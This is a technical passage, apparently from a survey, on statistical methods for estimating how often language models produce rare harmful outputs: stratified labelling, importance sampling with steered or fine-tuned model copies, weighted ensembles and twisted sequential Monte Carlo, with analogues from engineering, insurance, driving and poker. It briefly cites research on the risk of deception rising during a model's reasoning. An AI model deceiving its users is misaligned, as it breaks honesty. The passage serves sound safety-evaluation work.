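If the evaluator labels the same fraction of each stratum, with n labels in total, the variance is (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, the same as with the control variate. The evaluator can reduce it further only by labelling the strata at different rates. The best split, called Neyman allocation, gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to its size times its standard deviation, and the variance becomes $(s\sigma_1 + (1-s)\sigma_0)^2/n$.

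Caught failures make up a share pr of all runs and false alarms a share (1 − p)f, so $s\sigma_1$ is the square root of pr(1 − p)f. The same step for the unflagged runs gives the square root of p(1 − r)(1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing by the plain variance p(1 − p) leaves a variance ratio of

$$\left(\sqrt{rf}+\sqrt{(1-r)(1-f)}\right)^2$$

The ratio doesn't depend on the failure rate, so a flag with a given recall and false-positive rate is just as useful for a failure that occurs once in a million runs as for one that occurs once in a hundred, provided the pool is large enough. For the example flag, the two roots are 0.030 and 0.316, and the ratio is (0.030 + 0.316)² = 0.12. With 99% recall, the roots are 0.031 and 0.100, and the ratio falls to 0.017.

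The table shows how many times smaller the variance becomes in each use of the flag.

| Recall | False-positive rate | As a control variate, p = 0.0001 | Stratified labelling, any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.08 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 58 |
| 95% | 1% | 1.01 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.01 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 1.71 | 2.0 |

The signal in the table that works best as a control variate works worst for choosing which runs to label. Missed failures limit the gain from choosing runs this way, because even with no false alarms the variance ratio cannot fall below 1 − r, where r is the recall. The gain is therefore at most tenfold at 90% recall and a hundredfold at 99%. False alarms matter much less, since they waste only the effort of labelling harmless runs. A threshold for choosing runs should therefore be low, unlike one for a control variate.

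The gain also requires a large pool. In the best split for the example flag, 8.7% of the labels go to flagged runs, which make up 0.11% of the pool. This split reaches a relative standard error of 10% with about 120,000 labels instead of a million, but about 10,400 of those labels must go to flagged runs, and it takes about 9.5 million runs to produce that many. With a pool of 5 million, the evaluator can reach the same error by labelling all 5,450 flagged runs and about 122,000 others. With a pool of one million, the flag doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the pool contains only about 100 failures and the evaluator would have to find all of them to reach that error.

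At one cent per run and two dollars per label, the 5-million-run design costs about $305,000, compared with $1.93 million for the best control-variate design.

### When the recall is unknown

The best split of labels between the strata depends on the flag's recall, which the evaluator may have to guess. The estimate is unbiased for any split, as long as each stratum gets a random sample of labels, and a wrong guess usually raises the variance fairly little. An evaluator who plans for 99% recall when the truth is 90% still reduces the variance 7.4-fold instead of 8.3-fold. Giving half of the labels to each stratum reduces it fivefold at 90% recall, and at worst doubles the variance of plain random sampling if the flag is useless.

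Labelling only the flagged runs is a serious mistake, because it measures pr rather than p and nothing in the data would reveal the difference. In the 120,000-label design, about 109,000 labels go to unflagged runs and find only 1.1 failures on average, but each of those failures adds about 9% of p to the estimate. About a third of the time, they will find none. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.000027 on the rate of missed failures, and if the flagged stratum contributed 0.00009, the recall is probably at least 77%.

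A guide with low recall can be good for finding failures but poor for estimating how common they are. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to rank the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B had not failed in five tries. When they ran each prompt 150 times, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that eventually failed, two and a half times what a random tenth would contain. Flagging the top tenth would therefore help someone looking for failures. But the flag has a recall of 25% and a false-positive rate of about 7%, so using it to estimate the share of prompts that can fail would reduce the variance by only 7%.

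### Active testing

In machine learning, active testing means choosing which test cases to label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this on three question-answering benchmarks and one image benchmark. Both methods use a smaller model as the surrogate. It answers each question ten times, and questions on which its answers disagree count as uncertain.

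They first adapted an existing method that picks uncertain questions more often and weights each result by the inverse of its probability of being picked. It did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks, even with a better measure of uncertainty. The problem was questions on which the surrogate had low uncertainty but the larger model was wrong. The method rarely picked these, so each one it did pick received an enormous weight.

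Stratifying worked better. They sorted the questions into five strata by the surrogate's uncertainty and approximated each stratum's standard deviation from the surrogate's agreement with itself. This reduced the squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels, and saved an average of 22.9% of the labels over a range of budgets.

These savings are far below eightfold mainly because wrong answers are common on such benchmarks, so the strata have similar standard deviations and labelling some much more than others gains little. The method also deliberately limits how unevenly it labels strata. It adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is at most 0.5, so no stratum is labelled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. In the rare-failure example, the best labelling rate for flagged runs is 87 times the rate for the rest.

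### Making failures common

Choosing carefully which runs to label does not reduce the number of runs needed. For a 10% relative standard error, the pool has to contain at least 100 failures, so at p = 0.000001 someone has to generate 100 million runs before any labelling starts. Reducing that number requires generating the runs differently.

Importance sampling generates them from a proposal, here an altered copy of the model that fails often. Every text x has a probability P(x) under the original model and Q(x) under the altered one, and both are products of next-token probabilities that the two models compute exactly. The estimate is the average of wY over draws from the altered model, with the weight

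$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \prod_t \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

If the original model writes a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered model writes it once in four, each occurrence in the altered model's samples counts as 0.0004 of a failure. This weighting cancels out the altered model's failure rate. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

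Its precision depends on two things, which Yang and colleagues separate in a formula. Let a be the share of the altered model's runs that fail, and let D be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. The relative variance per run is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}+\frac{D}{a}$$

With a = 0.5 and equal weights, this equals 1, and 100 runs give a relative standard error of 10% however small p is.

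Keeping the weights nearly equal is the hard part, because each weight is a product of per-token ratios and small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. D is then about 0.65 for a 50-token answer, and 230 runs are enough for a 10% error. For a 500-token answer, D is about 147, and the same precision takes about 30,000 runs.

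### Altered activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. A larger shift raises a, but it also raises D.

Two refinements keep the altered model close to the original. The first uses the altered model only for the first few tokens and lets the original finish the answer, so every later token has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to D. This suits harmful answers because their opening often determines how they continue. The second mixes the two models' next-token probabilities at every step. For each target model, the team chose the strength of the shift, the switching point and the mixture on a tenth of the queries, then used the same settings for all the queries.

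They tested five models on the 313 harmful requests in their benchmark, drawing 1,000 answers per request from the altered version of each model and comparing the results with plain counts from 10,000 answers. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made things up in reply to innocent questions. Overall, importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the advantage was greater for rarer behaviour. Estimating probabilities of about 0.0001 took about 500 samples.

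The reference values are weak at that level, as the team acknowledges. A failure with p = 0.0001 occurs once in 10,000 answers on average, and the comparison left out queries with no occurrences, which biases the remaining reference values upward. For queries with a true rate of 0.0001, the remaining values average about 0.00016. For a true rate of 0.00001, the average would be ten times too high. The experiment therefore supports the method well for probabilities around 0.001 and above, but provides much less evidence about the smaller estimates the method also produced, one of them as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

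Very small estimates for single prompts may not matter much. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target, the probabilities changed by orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was 0.00000093 with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. That rewording alone would bring the average over all 25 to at least 0.0076. If users phrase their requests in many ways, an evaluator who wants the overall failure rate should sample more wordings before refining the estimate for any one of them.

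### Missed failure modes

An altered model can fail very often and still be a bad proposal. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, with probabilities 0.00009 and 0.00001. The altered model fails in the first way half the time, but in the second way only once in a million runs, a tenth as often as the original. A failure of the first kind then has a weight of 0.00018, and one of the second kind has a weight of 10.

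An evaluator who draws 1,000 runs will almost certainly see about 500 failures of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate will then be about 0.00009, with an apparent relative standard error of 3%. About once in a thousand repetitions, the sample will include a failure of the second kind, and the estimate will jump to about 0.01, a hundred times the true rate. These jumps make the estimator unbiased, but they also give it the same variance as plain sampling. Nearly everyone who uses it will report an estimate that is 10% too low, with a small standard error.

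The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, would not help here. It is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones, and it looks perfect because all the observed failures have the same weight. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own method and use the effective sample size only to guide training.

A standard safeguard is to take some of the runs from the original model, which bounds the weights, as Hesterberg (1995) explains in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If a tenth of the runs come from the original model, the mixture gives every text at least a tenth of its original probability, so no weight can exceed 10. Each run has to come entirely from one model. Mixing the two models' probabilities at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, bounds the ratio for each token, but those bounds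 multiply over the length of the text. With an even mixture and a 100-token answer, the weight could in principle reach $2^{100}$, compared with at most 2 for an even mixture of whole runs.

The mixture limits the damage from missed failures but doesn't make them easy to find. Suppose a tenth of the runs come from the original model, which produces a certain failure with probability 0.00001, and the altered model never produces it. That failure will appear on average once in a million runs.

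### Altered weights

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to build their proposal, and at very low failure rates there may be none. Iterative Unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, needs no examples. It trains a copy of the model on an objective with two parts. The first is a surrogate, computed from next-token probabilities, that rises as the failure becomes more likely, even on runs where no failure occurs. The second penalises the copy for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities, which limits how uneven the importance weights can become. This penalty grows when the observed weights become too unequal. The final estimate uses new runs and the exact weights.

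The surrogate needs high recall but not high precision, for the same reason as in stratified labelling. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, a surrogate for the deletion command alone would work. It would waste some runs on agents that issue the command without having gained the permissions, but a surrogate that missed one route to the deletion could give runs that take that route huge weights.

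Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, most of them the appearance of a particular token. For tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token texts from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 runs to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the truth (a quantile log error of 1), while plain sampling would need 92 million. With training compute included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at every level of accuracy they plotted.

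Training takes 38,400 runs per event, so the method saves compute only when failures are rare enough. For three given words in a fixed order, it started saving compute at a probability somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.00003. Allowing the words in any order made the task harder because the altered model had to cover every ordering, and even at a probability of 0.0000037 the gain in compute was only elevenfold. When Yang and colleagues applied the same training to activations or output scores instead of weights, the gains on long texts were smaller.

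Importance sampling is unnecessary for estimating how often a single token or exact word sequence appears, because next-token probabilities from ordinary runs already give the answer. Yang and colleagues used these probabilities only to obtain reference values, with relative standard errors of about 1% for the rarest events, because most failures cannot be estimated this way. Their results on token events show that a trained proposal can cover a very rare event whose probability is known. No one has tested whether it can cover all the ways of wording a harmful answer, and the surrogate would be much harder to write for that case.

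### Regrowing and copying partial outputs

Other methods leave the model unaltered and change which of its outputs survive. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a complete text, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. If the new text has a higher score φ for the property of interest, they keep it. If its score is lower, they keep it with a probability that shrinks with the difference. Repeated many times, this produces texts in proportion to

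$$P(x)\,e^{b\varphi(x)}$$

where b sets the strength of the bias. When the model itself writes the new endings and the length is fixed, the text probabilities cancel, and a drop of d in the score is accepted with probability $e^{-bd}$. At b = 0.5, a drop of 2 survives 37% of the time.

They run this at several values of b and pool the texts. The pooled weights depend on a normalising constant for each b, which they estimate from the same texts by solving a set of equations. The final estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the number of texts grows, but it is not exactly unbiased for a fixed number of texts. Dorman and colleagues use the target property as the score throughout, but they note that if the target takes a lot of resources to compute, a correlated quantity that takes fewer could guide the sampling instead. A probe could provide that quantity,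 and a judge model would then label only the texts that the sampler keeps.

Consecutive texts share their beginnings, so the sampler moves slowly between very different kinds of failure. Yang and colleagues ran it on their single-token events with 1.38 times the compute of their own method. The sampler was accurate for moderately rare tokens but never produced a token with a probability below about 0.00001.

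Weighted ensemble, which Liu and colleagues took from molecular simulation, works on many unfinished answers at once. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look suspicious. The method puts those two in one bin and the other 98 in another, then gives each bin 50 places. The suspicious bin now holds 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and the other bin holds 50 answers, each with a weight of 0.0196. The model continues all 100 independently, and the process repeats at the next checkpoint. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

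Each bin keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. This is stratified labelling done during generation, and it has the same weakness. An answer that starts in the harmless-looking bin and later fails adds about twice as much to the estimate as it would under plain sampling.

Liu and colleagues compared several signals for choosing the bins. They used TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, and a prompt that led to a toxic story with a probability of about 0.0000124. The table gives the gain over plain sampling, measured in samples. The gains in the last two rows are calculated from the spread of the estimates over 40 repetitions, using the same formula as the published gains.

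| Method | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|
| Bins from activations early on, then from the toxicity score | 2.16 |
| Bins from the toxicity score alone | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 0.62 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.47 |

Using activations turned a loss into a gain. The first few words of a story give a toxicity score little information, but the activations apparently already carry some information about where the story is heading. The twofold gain is still modest, and it comes from the best of several settings. Another choice of activations gave a factor of 1.01. With forty repetitions, the variance is also uncertain by a third or more in either direction. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the activation-based version came closer to the reference values than the competing methods in all three categories reported in the main text. But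 with five repetitions each and failure rates of 0.25% to 3.8%, these results are weak evidence about rare failures.

The low figures for the two rival methods conflict with the gains that Angell and colleagues found. Neither result is conclusive, because the two studies differ considerably in the rarity of the events and the size of the models, and Liu and colleagues were tuning other people's methods for a new task.

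Weighted ensemble estimates also stay more accurate when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues generated samples for one toxicity threshold and reused them for a lower one. Lowering the threshold raised the reference probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029. The activation-based estimates were within about 2% of the new reference. The two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had learned to produce only the most toxic stories.

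### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Weighted ensemble needs only a rough grouping of partial outputs. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied to language models, uses a numerical prediction called a twist. For a rare failure, the ideal twist is the probability that a partial output will end in that failure, which is also the ideal potential. The method chooses which partial outputs to copy using the same prediction that a control variate uses to subtract noise.

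At each checkpoint, a partial output receives a weight equal to its new twist divided by its old one. If the predicted risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, the weight is 10, and the output gets ten times as many copies as one whose risk did not change. The twist can also alter the next-token probabilities, in which case the weight includes the usual likelihood ratio. In the final weight, the actual outcome replaces the new twist. The estimate is the product of the average weights at all checkpoints. The twists cancel along each path, so a bad twist adds variance but no bias. *Foresight* (2026), which uses the method for rare events in simulated dynamics, states that the estimate is unbiased regardless of how accurate the learned parts are.

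Learning the twist is difficult when failures are rare, because almost every training example is harmless. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* addresses this by repeatedly retraining the base model on the method's own output, which gradually makes the wanted texts less rare. In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, four of the researchers behind weighted ensemble, proposed an adaptive multilevel version for rare events.

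Multilevel methods replace one rare event with a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) writes a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities for increasingly severe events, and chooses the severity thresholds during sampling. If there are six thresholds, and one in ten runs that reach each level pass its threshold, the probability of passing all six is 0.000001. Estimating this with a 10% relative error takes about 5,400 independent samples at each level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice, the samples at each level are generated from those that passed the previous threshold, so they are not independent and provide less information. The method also needs a score that measures partial progress towards the rare event, which a yes/no label does not. Activations may provide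 such a score, and another group uses a multilevel method directly in activation space.

### Adding a control variate to importance sampling

Control variates are weak when failures are rare, and importance sampling addresses this by sampling from an altered model that fails more often. If half of the altered model's runs fail, a flag with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a ρ² of about 0.82 instead of 0.074. Having many failures also makes the coefficient easy to fit. The activations require no extra forward pass, because the original model already has to process every text to compute the text's importance weight, and a probe can read the activations during that pass.

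But there may be little left to save. With equal weights, 100 labelled runs give a 10% relative error, and the flag would cut the number needed for that error to about 18. At two dollars per label, this saves 164 dollars, minus the cost of scoring enough extra runs to estimate the flag's average under the proposal. With unequal weights, many more labels are needed, but most of the noise comes from the weights, and a flag that only predicts whether a run fails cannot remove it. If a = 0.5 and D = 147, even a perfect flag would remove only about 0.3% of the variance. Re and colleagues faced a similar problem when they added potentials to Dorman's samples and got a median reduction of 12%.

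A better control for uneven weights comes from the proposals themselves. Suppose the evaluator draws whole runs from a mixture of models with probabilities $Q_j$ and shares $\alpha_j$, one of which may be the original:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j Q_j(x), \qquad C_j(x) = \frac{Q_j(x)}{Q_{\text{mix}}(x)} - 1$$

Each $C_j$ is a probability ratio minus one, so its mean under the mixture is exactly zero and doesn't have to be estimated from extra scored runs. Amini and colleagues discuss a similar control variate for comparing two models.

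He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, credit Owen and Zhou (2000) with showing that these controls limit how much worse the mixture can be than the best proposal in it. The argument is short. With a coefficient of p on $C_j$, one run's estimate differs from p by

$$\frac{P(x)Y - p\,Q_j(x)}{Q_{\text{mix}}(x)}$$

Since $Q_{\text{mix}}$ is never smaller than $\alpha_j Q_j$, the variance is at most $1/\alpha_j$ times what model j would give on its own, and using the best coefficients can only lower it. With two models in equal shares, the variance is at most twice that of the better model, and the evaluator does not need to know which model is better.

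The controls matter most when one proposal is very good. An altered model that produced only failures, in the same proportions as the original model produces them, would give a perfect estimate on its own, since every run would have the weight p. Using the original model for half of the runs, as a precaution, makes about half of the outcomes zero and the other half 2p, which raises the relative variance per run from 0 to 1. The control for the altered model is +1 on the failures and −1 on the rest, so it tracks the outcome exactly and removes the added variance.

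An evaluator who already uses a defensive mixture should add these controls, because calculating the weights already requires all of the probabilities and the only extra step is a regression. The controls do not protect against a failure mode that none of the altered models produces. For such a failure, the bound guarantees only the precision of plain sampling with as many runs as the mixture draws from the original model.

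Other fields have been slow to adopt the combination. *Revisiting Controlled Mixture Sampling for Rendering Applications* (Hua, Grittmann and Slusallek, 2023) reports that earlier versions had no practical success in computer graphics, chiefly because the theory assumes one mixture tuned for one integral. Language model evaluations have the same mismatch when they use one set of proposals for hundreds of prompts, since the best coefficients differ from prompt to prompt. Proposals that change during sampling cause a separate difficulty. *A Quadrature Rule combining Control Variates and Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Leluc, Portier and colleagues) addresses it by letting the control variates work with draws from a changing distribution.

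## Surrogate models in engineering and game evaluation

Structural engineers, insurers, vehicle testers and poker researchers had to measure rare or noisy outcomes long before language model researchers did. They report gains from a few-fold to several thousandfold. How much of these gains would carry over to language models depends on why the surrogates in those fields predicted outcomes so well.

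### Surrogates that build the proposal

To estimate the probability that a roof will buckle, an engineer starts with a distribution for uncertain inputs such as the roof's thickness and the stiffness of its material. For any set of inputs, a detailed simulation computes a safety margin, and the roof fails if the margin is zero or less. Fitting a surrogate to a few hundred simulations and counting its predicted failures takes less computation, but according to *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012), the resulting estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, even if the engineer refines the surrogate adaptively.

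Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity Importance Sampling*, use the surrogate only to choose where to run the full simulation. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. Run the surrogate on many inputs from the original distribution and keep the ones it classifies as failures.
2. Fit a proposal to those inputs, for example a mixture of normal distributions.
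3. Draw new inputs from the proposal and run the full simulation on each.
4. Average the failures with the usual importance weights.

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every input that the original distribution can, as *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) notes. Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over importance sampling that uses only the full simulation.

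Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, use a surrogate that also measures its own uncertainty. Kriging, a method of interpolating between known points, gives each input x a predicted margin and a standard deviation. From these they calculate π(x), the probability that the margin is zero or less. They then sample inputs in proportion to π(x) times their original density. The importance weight of an input is the average of π over the original distribution, divided by π(x), so the failure probability splits into two factors:

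$$p = \mathrm{E}[\pi(X)] \times \mathrm{E}_{h}\!\left[\frac{Y}{\pi(X)}\right]$$

Here h is the proposal. The first factor is the surrogate's failure probability, which requires no runs of the full simulation. The second is a correction factor, which does require full runs but equals 1 if the surrogate is perfect.

They first tested the method on a simple formula with 2, 50 or 100 random inputs, aiming for a relative standard error of 2%. The last column includes the runs that trained the surrogate.

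| Inputs | Surrogate's failure probability | Correction factor | Corrected estimate | Plain runs | Runs with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00503 | 1 | 0.00503 | 522,000 | 112 |
| 50 | 0.00195 | 0.99 | 0.00193 | 1,100,000 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 0.00183 | 0.93 | 0.00170 | 1,450,000 | 2,700 |

The gain fell from about 4,700-fold to 540-fold as the surrogate became less accurate in higher dimensions. The first row is also slightly too optimistic, because all 100 runs used for the correction agreed with the surrogate, which made the calculated error zero. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the failures the surrogate predicted could still be false alarms.

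The second test was a simulated shell roof with a failure probability of about 0.00013. The method used roughly 10,000 runs to reach a relative standard error of 13.75%. Plain sampling would need about 400,000 runs for the same error, so the gain was about fortyfold, much less than on the simple formula. Subset simulation, a multilevel method, used 20,000 runs for a slightly smaller error.

Missed failures are a problem here, as with any proposal distribution, because a failure in a region that the surrogate scores as safe is rarely sampled and gets a very large weight when it is.

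### Why engineers seldom subtract the surrogate

Suppose a surrogate flags every failure and 0.1% of harmless inputs, and the failure rate p is 0.0001. About one flagged input in 11 is then a failure. Using the flag as a control variate with a known mean removes about 9% of the variance, so a relative standard error of 10% still takes about 909,000 full runs. Alternatively, the engineer can run the full simulation only on flagged inputs and multiply the failure rate among them by the share of all inputs that the surrogate flags. This takes about 1,000 full runs for the same precision.

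Even with the control variate, almost all of the full runs are on inputs that were never likely to fail. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) gives this as the reason for changing how inputs are sampled when failures are rare. Lam and Meesena likewise list importance sampling and multilevel splitting as the standard methods, but warn that a badly tuned importance sampler can perform very poorly.

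Some methods do use subtraction. In a list of earlier work, Peherstorfer places control variates under multilevel methods, which combine several versions of the same simulation at different levels of detail. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) combines subtraction with importance sampling. It writes the failure probability as the surrogate's failure probability plus the average difference between the full model's failure indicator and the surrogate's, and estimates both terms from a mixture of proposal distributions. This is a control variate with a coefficient of 1, which is much less risky than it would be on a plain random sample because the proposals make failures common in the sample.

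In these engineering problems, all the randomness is in the inputs, so the surrogate can score millions of candidates before the full simulation runs once. A language model, however, can give different answers to the same prompt. A surrogate that reads only the prompt is therefore subject to the prompt-only limit, and one that reads the answer can score it only after the model has written it. This is why importance sampling for language models uses an altered copy of the model instead of a filter on prompts.

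The other advantage in engineering is the safety margin, which measures how close a structure came to failing. A roof that barely survives is almost as useful for fitting the surrogate as one that buckles, so a few hundred runs can locate the boundary of failure even if hardly any of them fail. A judge's yes/no verdict doesn't measure how close an answer came to failing. A severity score or a probe's output might partly replace the margin, but only if it rises steadily as an answer gets closer to the failure in question.

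### Sums dominated by one large term

In insurance mathematics, a control variate works for a very rare event. The goal is to estimate the probability that a sum of independent claims exceeds a high threshold γ, when a single claim can be enormous. According to *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013), this typically happens because one claim exceeds the threshold by itself. The Asmussen–Kroese estimator uses this fact.

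With d claims from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest. The probability is therefore d times the probability that the total exceeds γ and the last claim is the largest. The estimator samples only the other d − 1 claims. If their largest value is M and their sum is R, the last claim must exceed both M and γ − R. Its distribution is known, so one run gives

$$Z = d\,\bar F\bigl(\max(M,\ \gamma - R)\bigr)$$

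where $\bar F(x)$ is the probability that a single claim exceeds x.

For ten claims with $\bar F(x) = x^{-1.5}$ for x above 1, the probability that their sum exceeds 10,000 is about 0.00001, so plain sampling needs ten million runs for a relative standard error of 10%. Z is 0.000010045 if the other nine claims add up to 30 and 0.000010075 if they add up to 50, and nearly every run gives a similar value.

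The method so far is conditional Monte Carlo. A control variate becomes useful when the number of claims, N, is also random. A run with 5 claims then gives an estimate of about 0.000005 and a run with 15 gives about 0.000015, so most of the remaining noise comes from N. The quantity $N\bar F(\gamma)$ closely tracks that noise, and we know its mean because we know the mean of N. *Efficient simulation of ruin probabilities* (2020) uses this kind of control variate to estimate the probability that an insurer runs out of money.

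If N follows a geometric distribution with mean 5 and variance 30, the estimator needs about 120 runs for a 10% error because of the variation in N alone. The control removes nearly all of that variation. It would remove only about 0.0006% of the variance from a plain 0/1 count of the same event. The control works only because the conditional probability has already accounted for the event's rarity.

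*Exact and efficient simulation of tail probabilities of heavy-tailed infinite series* (2016) observes that importance sampling is the most studied technique for such sums, but that Asmussen–Kroese estimators have been more accurate numerically. However, these estimators depend on heavy tails. When very large claims are less likely, the total usually exceeds the threshold because most of the claims are fairly large, rather than because of a single claim.

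The closest equivalent in a language model is a failure that depends on one unlikely token, such as an opening "Sure" that leads to a harmful answer. The model computes the token's probability exactly, so an evaluator can use that probability in place of the sampled token. An agent that causes harm only after several slightly unlucky steps is more like the case without heavy tails.

### Crashes in simulated traffic

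Vehicle testers simulate traffic in which the other drivers behave like people, and count how often the automated car crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and reweights the results. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) added control variates to this method in a simplified overtaking scenario. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did the same in a more realistic version, with driver behaviour taken from recorded journeys.

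In both, a vehicle in the next lane may cut in front of the automated car, which may then fail to brake in time. Three surrogates, each a simple formula for how a car follows the one ahead, predict which manoeuvres would cause a crash. Each surrogate gives a proposal distribution, and the test samples manoeuvres from a mixture of the three. The control variates are again the proposals' probability ratios minus one.

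The simulation mixes the proposals again at every time step, so each sequence of choices counts as a separate proposal. Yang, Sun and colleagues calculate that ten proposals and ten seconds of driving, at ten steps per second, would give $10^{102}$ controls. They avoid so many controls by changing the traffic only at critical moments, when a surrogate predicts that a manoeuvre could lead to a crash. Three critical moments and three proposals give 27 combinations. They group the tests by the number of critical moments and fit the coefficients by regression within each group.

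The crash rates below are calculated from the number of plain tests each study needed, assuming 90% intervals in both.

| | Simplified traffic | Realistic traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate per test | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 4 million |
| Target half-width of the interval, relative to the crash rate | 10% | 30% |
| Plain tests | 55,000 | 121 million |
| With importance sampling | 385 | 6.76 million |
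| With importance sampling and controls | 12 | 592,000 |
| Average further gain from the controls | 28-fold | 6.8-fold |

The averages come from 100 repetitions in the simplified study and 200 reshuffles of the same test results in the realistic one. The figure of 12 tests is somewhat doubtful because a regression can fit a dozen results closely by chance, which makes the calculated interval too narrow. The realistic study is better evidence. In that study, importance sampling alone gave an average 14-fold gain, and adding the controls raised the overall gain to 93-fold.

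Yang, Sun and colleagues also varied the braking behaviour of the automated car. Averaged over these versions, the controls gave a further gain of about tenfold. The smallest gain, 6.8-fold, came when the car was identical to one of the surrogates. They explain that a mismatch between the car and the surrogates harms importance sampling more than the controls, so part of a large gain comes from correcting for a poor proposal. All the cars tested were simple car-following formulas from the same family as the surrogates. Real driving software would probably be harder to predict.

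These controls correlate well with the weighted outcomes because a crash depends on a few moments, and because the testers know the probability of every manoeuvre they alter. Language models fully meet the second condition, since both the original and the altered model compute exact next-token probabilities. An evaluator who mixes two models for the first five tokens of each answer would have 32 combinations of the two, few enough for a regression. Angell and colleagues mixed probabilities in a similar way but without such controls. It is less certain that language models meet the first condition. In Merrill and Srivastava's experiments, the sentences that sharply raised the risk of deception came, on average, more than halfway through the reasoning, and nothing marked them in advance.

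Vehicle testers do use plain control variates for common outcomes. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated average driving performance from a few real-world tests and many simulations of recorded scenarios. The correlations reached more than 0.9, and the variance fell by up to 82.9%. They call measuring tail events critical but outside their focus. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) still relies on importance sampling to estimate the crash rate itself, and changes the behaviour of only the other vehicle that matters most.

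### Luck in poker

The luck of the cards makes poker results noisy. In an 80,000-hand match, the program Claudico lost to professionals by a margin that players consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) uses a control variate to subtract the effect of luck.

They start with a value function, which estimates how much a player will win from any position. Suppose the next card has a 0.2 probability of being a heart, and that a heart would make the position worth 10 chips and any other card would make it worth −1. The average is 1.2 chips. If a heart comes, the player was lucky by 8.8 chips, so the method subtracts 8.8 from the result. Otherwise, it adds 2.2. The adjustment averages zero because the probabilities come from the rules of the game, so it causes no bias even if the values are wrong. The potentials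 that Re and colleagues apply to tokens use the same construction.

An earlier method, MIVAT, made this adjustment only for chance events. AIVAT also makes it for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and it averages over the private cards that player could have held. The opponent cannot see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the player held, so one hand of poker provides information about many.

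Burch and colleagues measured the spread of results over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played against itself:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 1 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 0.67 |
| MIVAT, averaged over private cards | 16.07 | 0.38 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 0.10 |

AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands. It worked almost as well against a much stronger opponent, even though the values it used came from a small, simplified version of the game.

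In the toy game Leduc hold'em, AIVAT's variance reduction depended heavily on those values. When both players used the strategy from which Burch and colleagues had calculated the values, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 3.51 chips to 0.006. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the reduction was only from 5.76 to 1.44. Adding the opponent's exact strategy raised the standard deviation to 1.78, probably because the extra corrections relied on values that did not fit that opponent.

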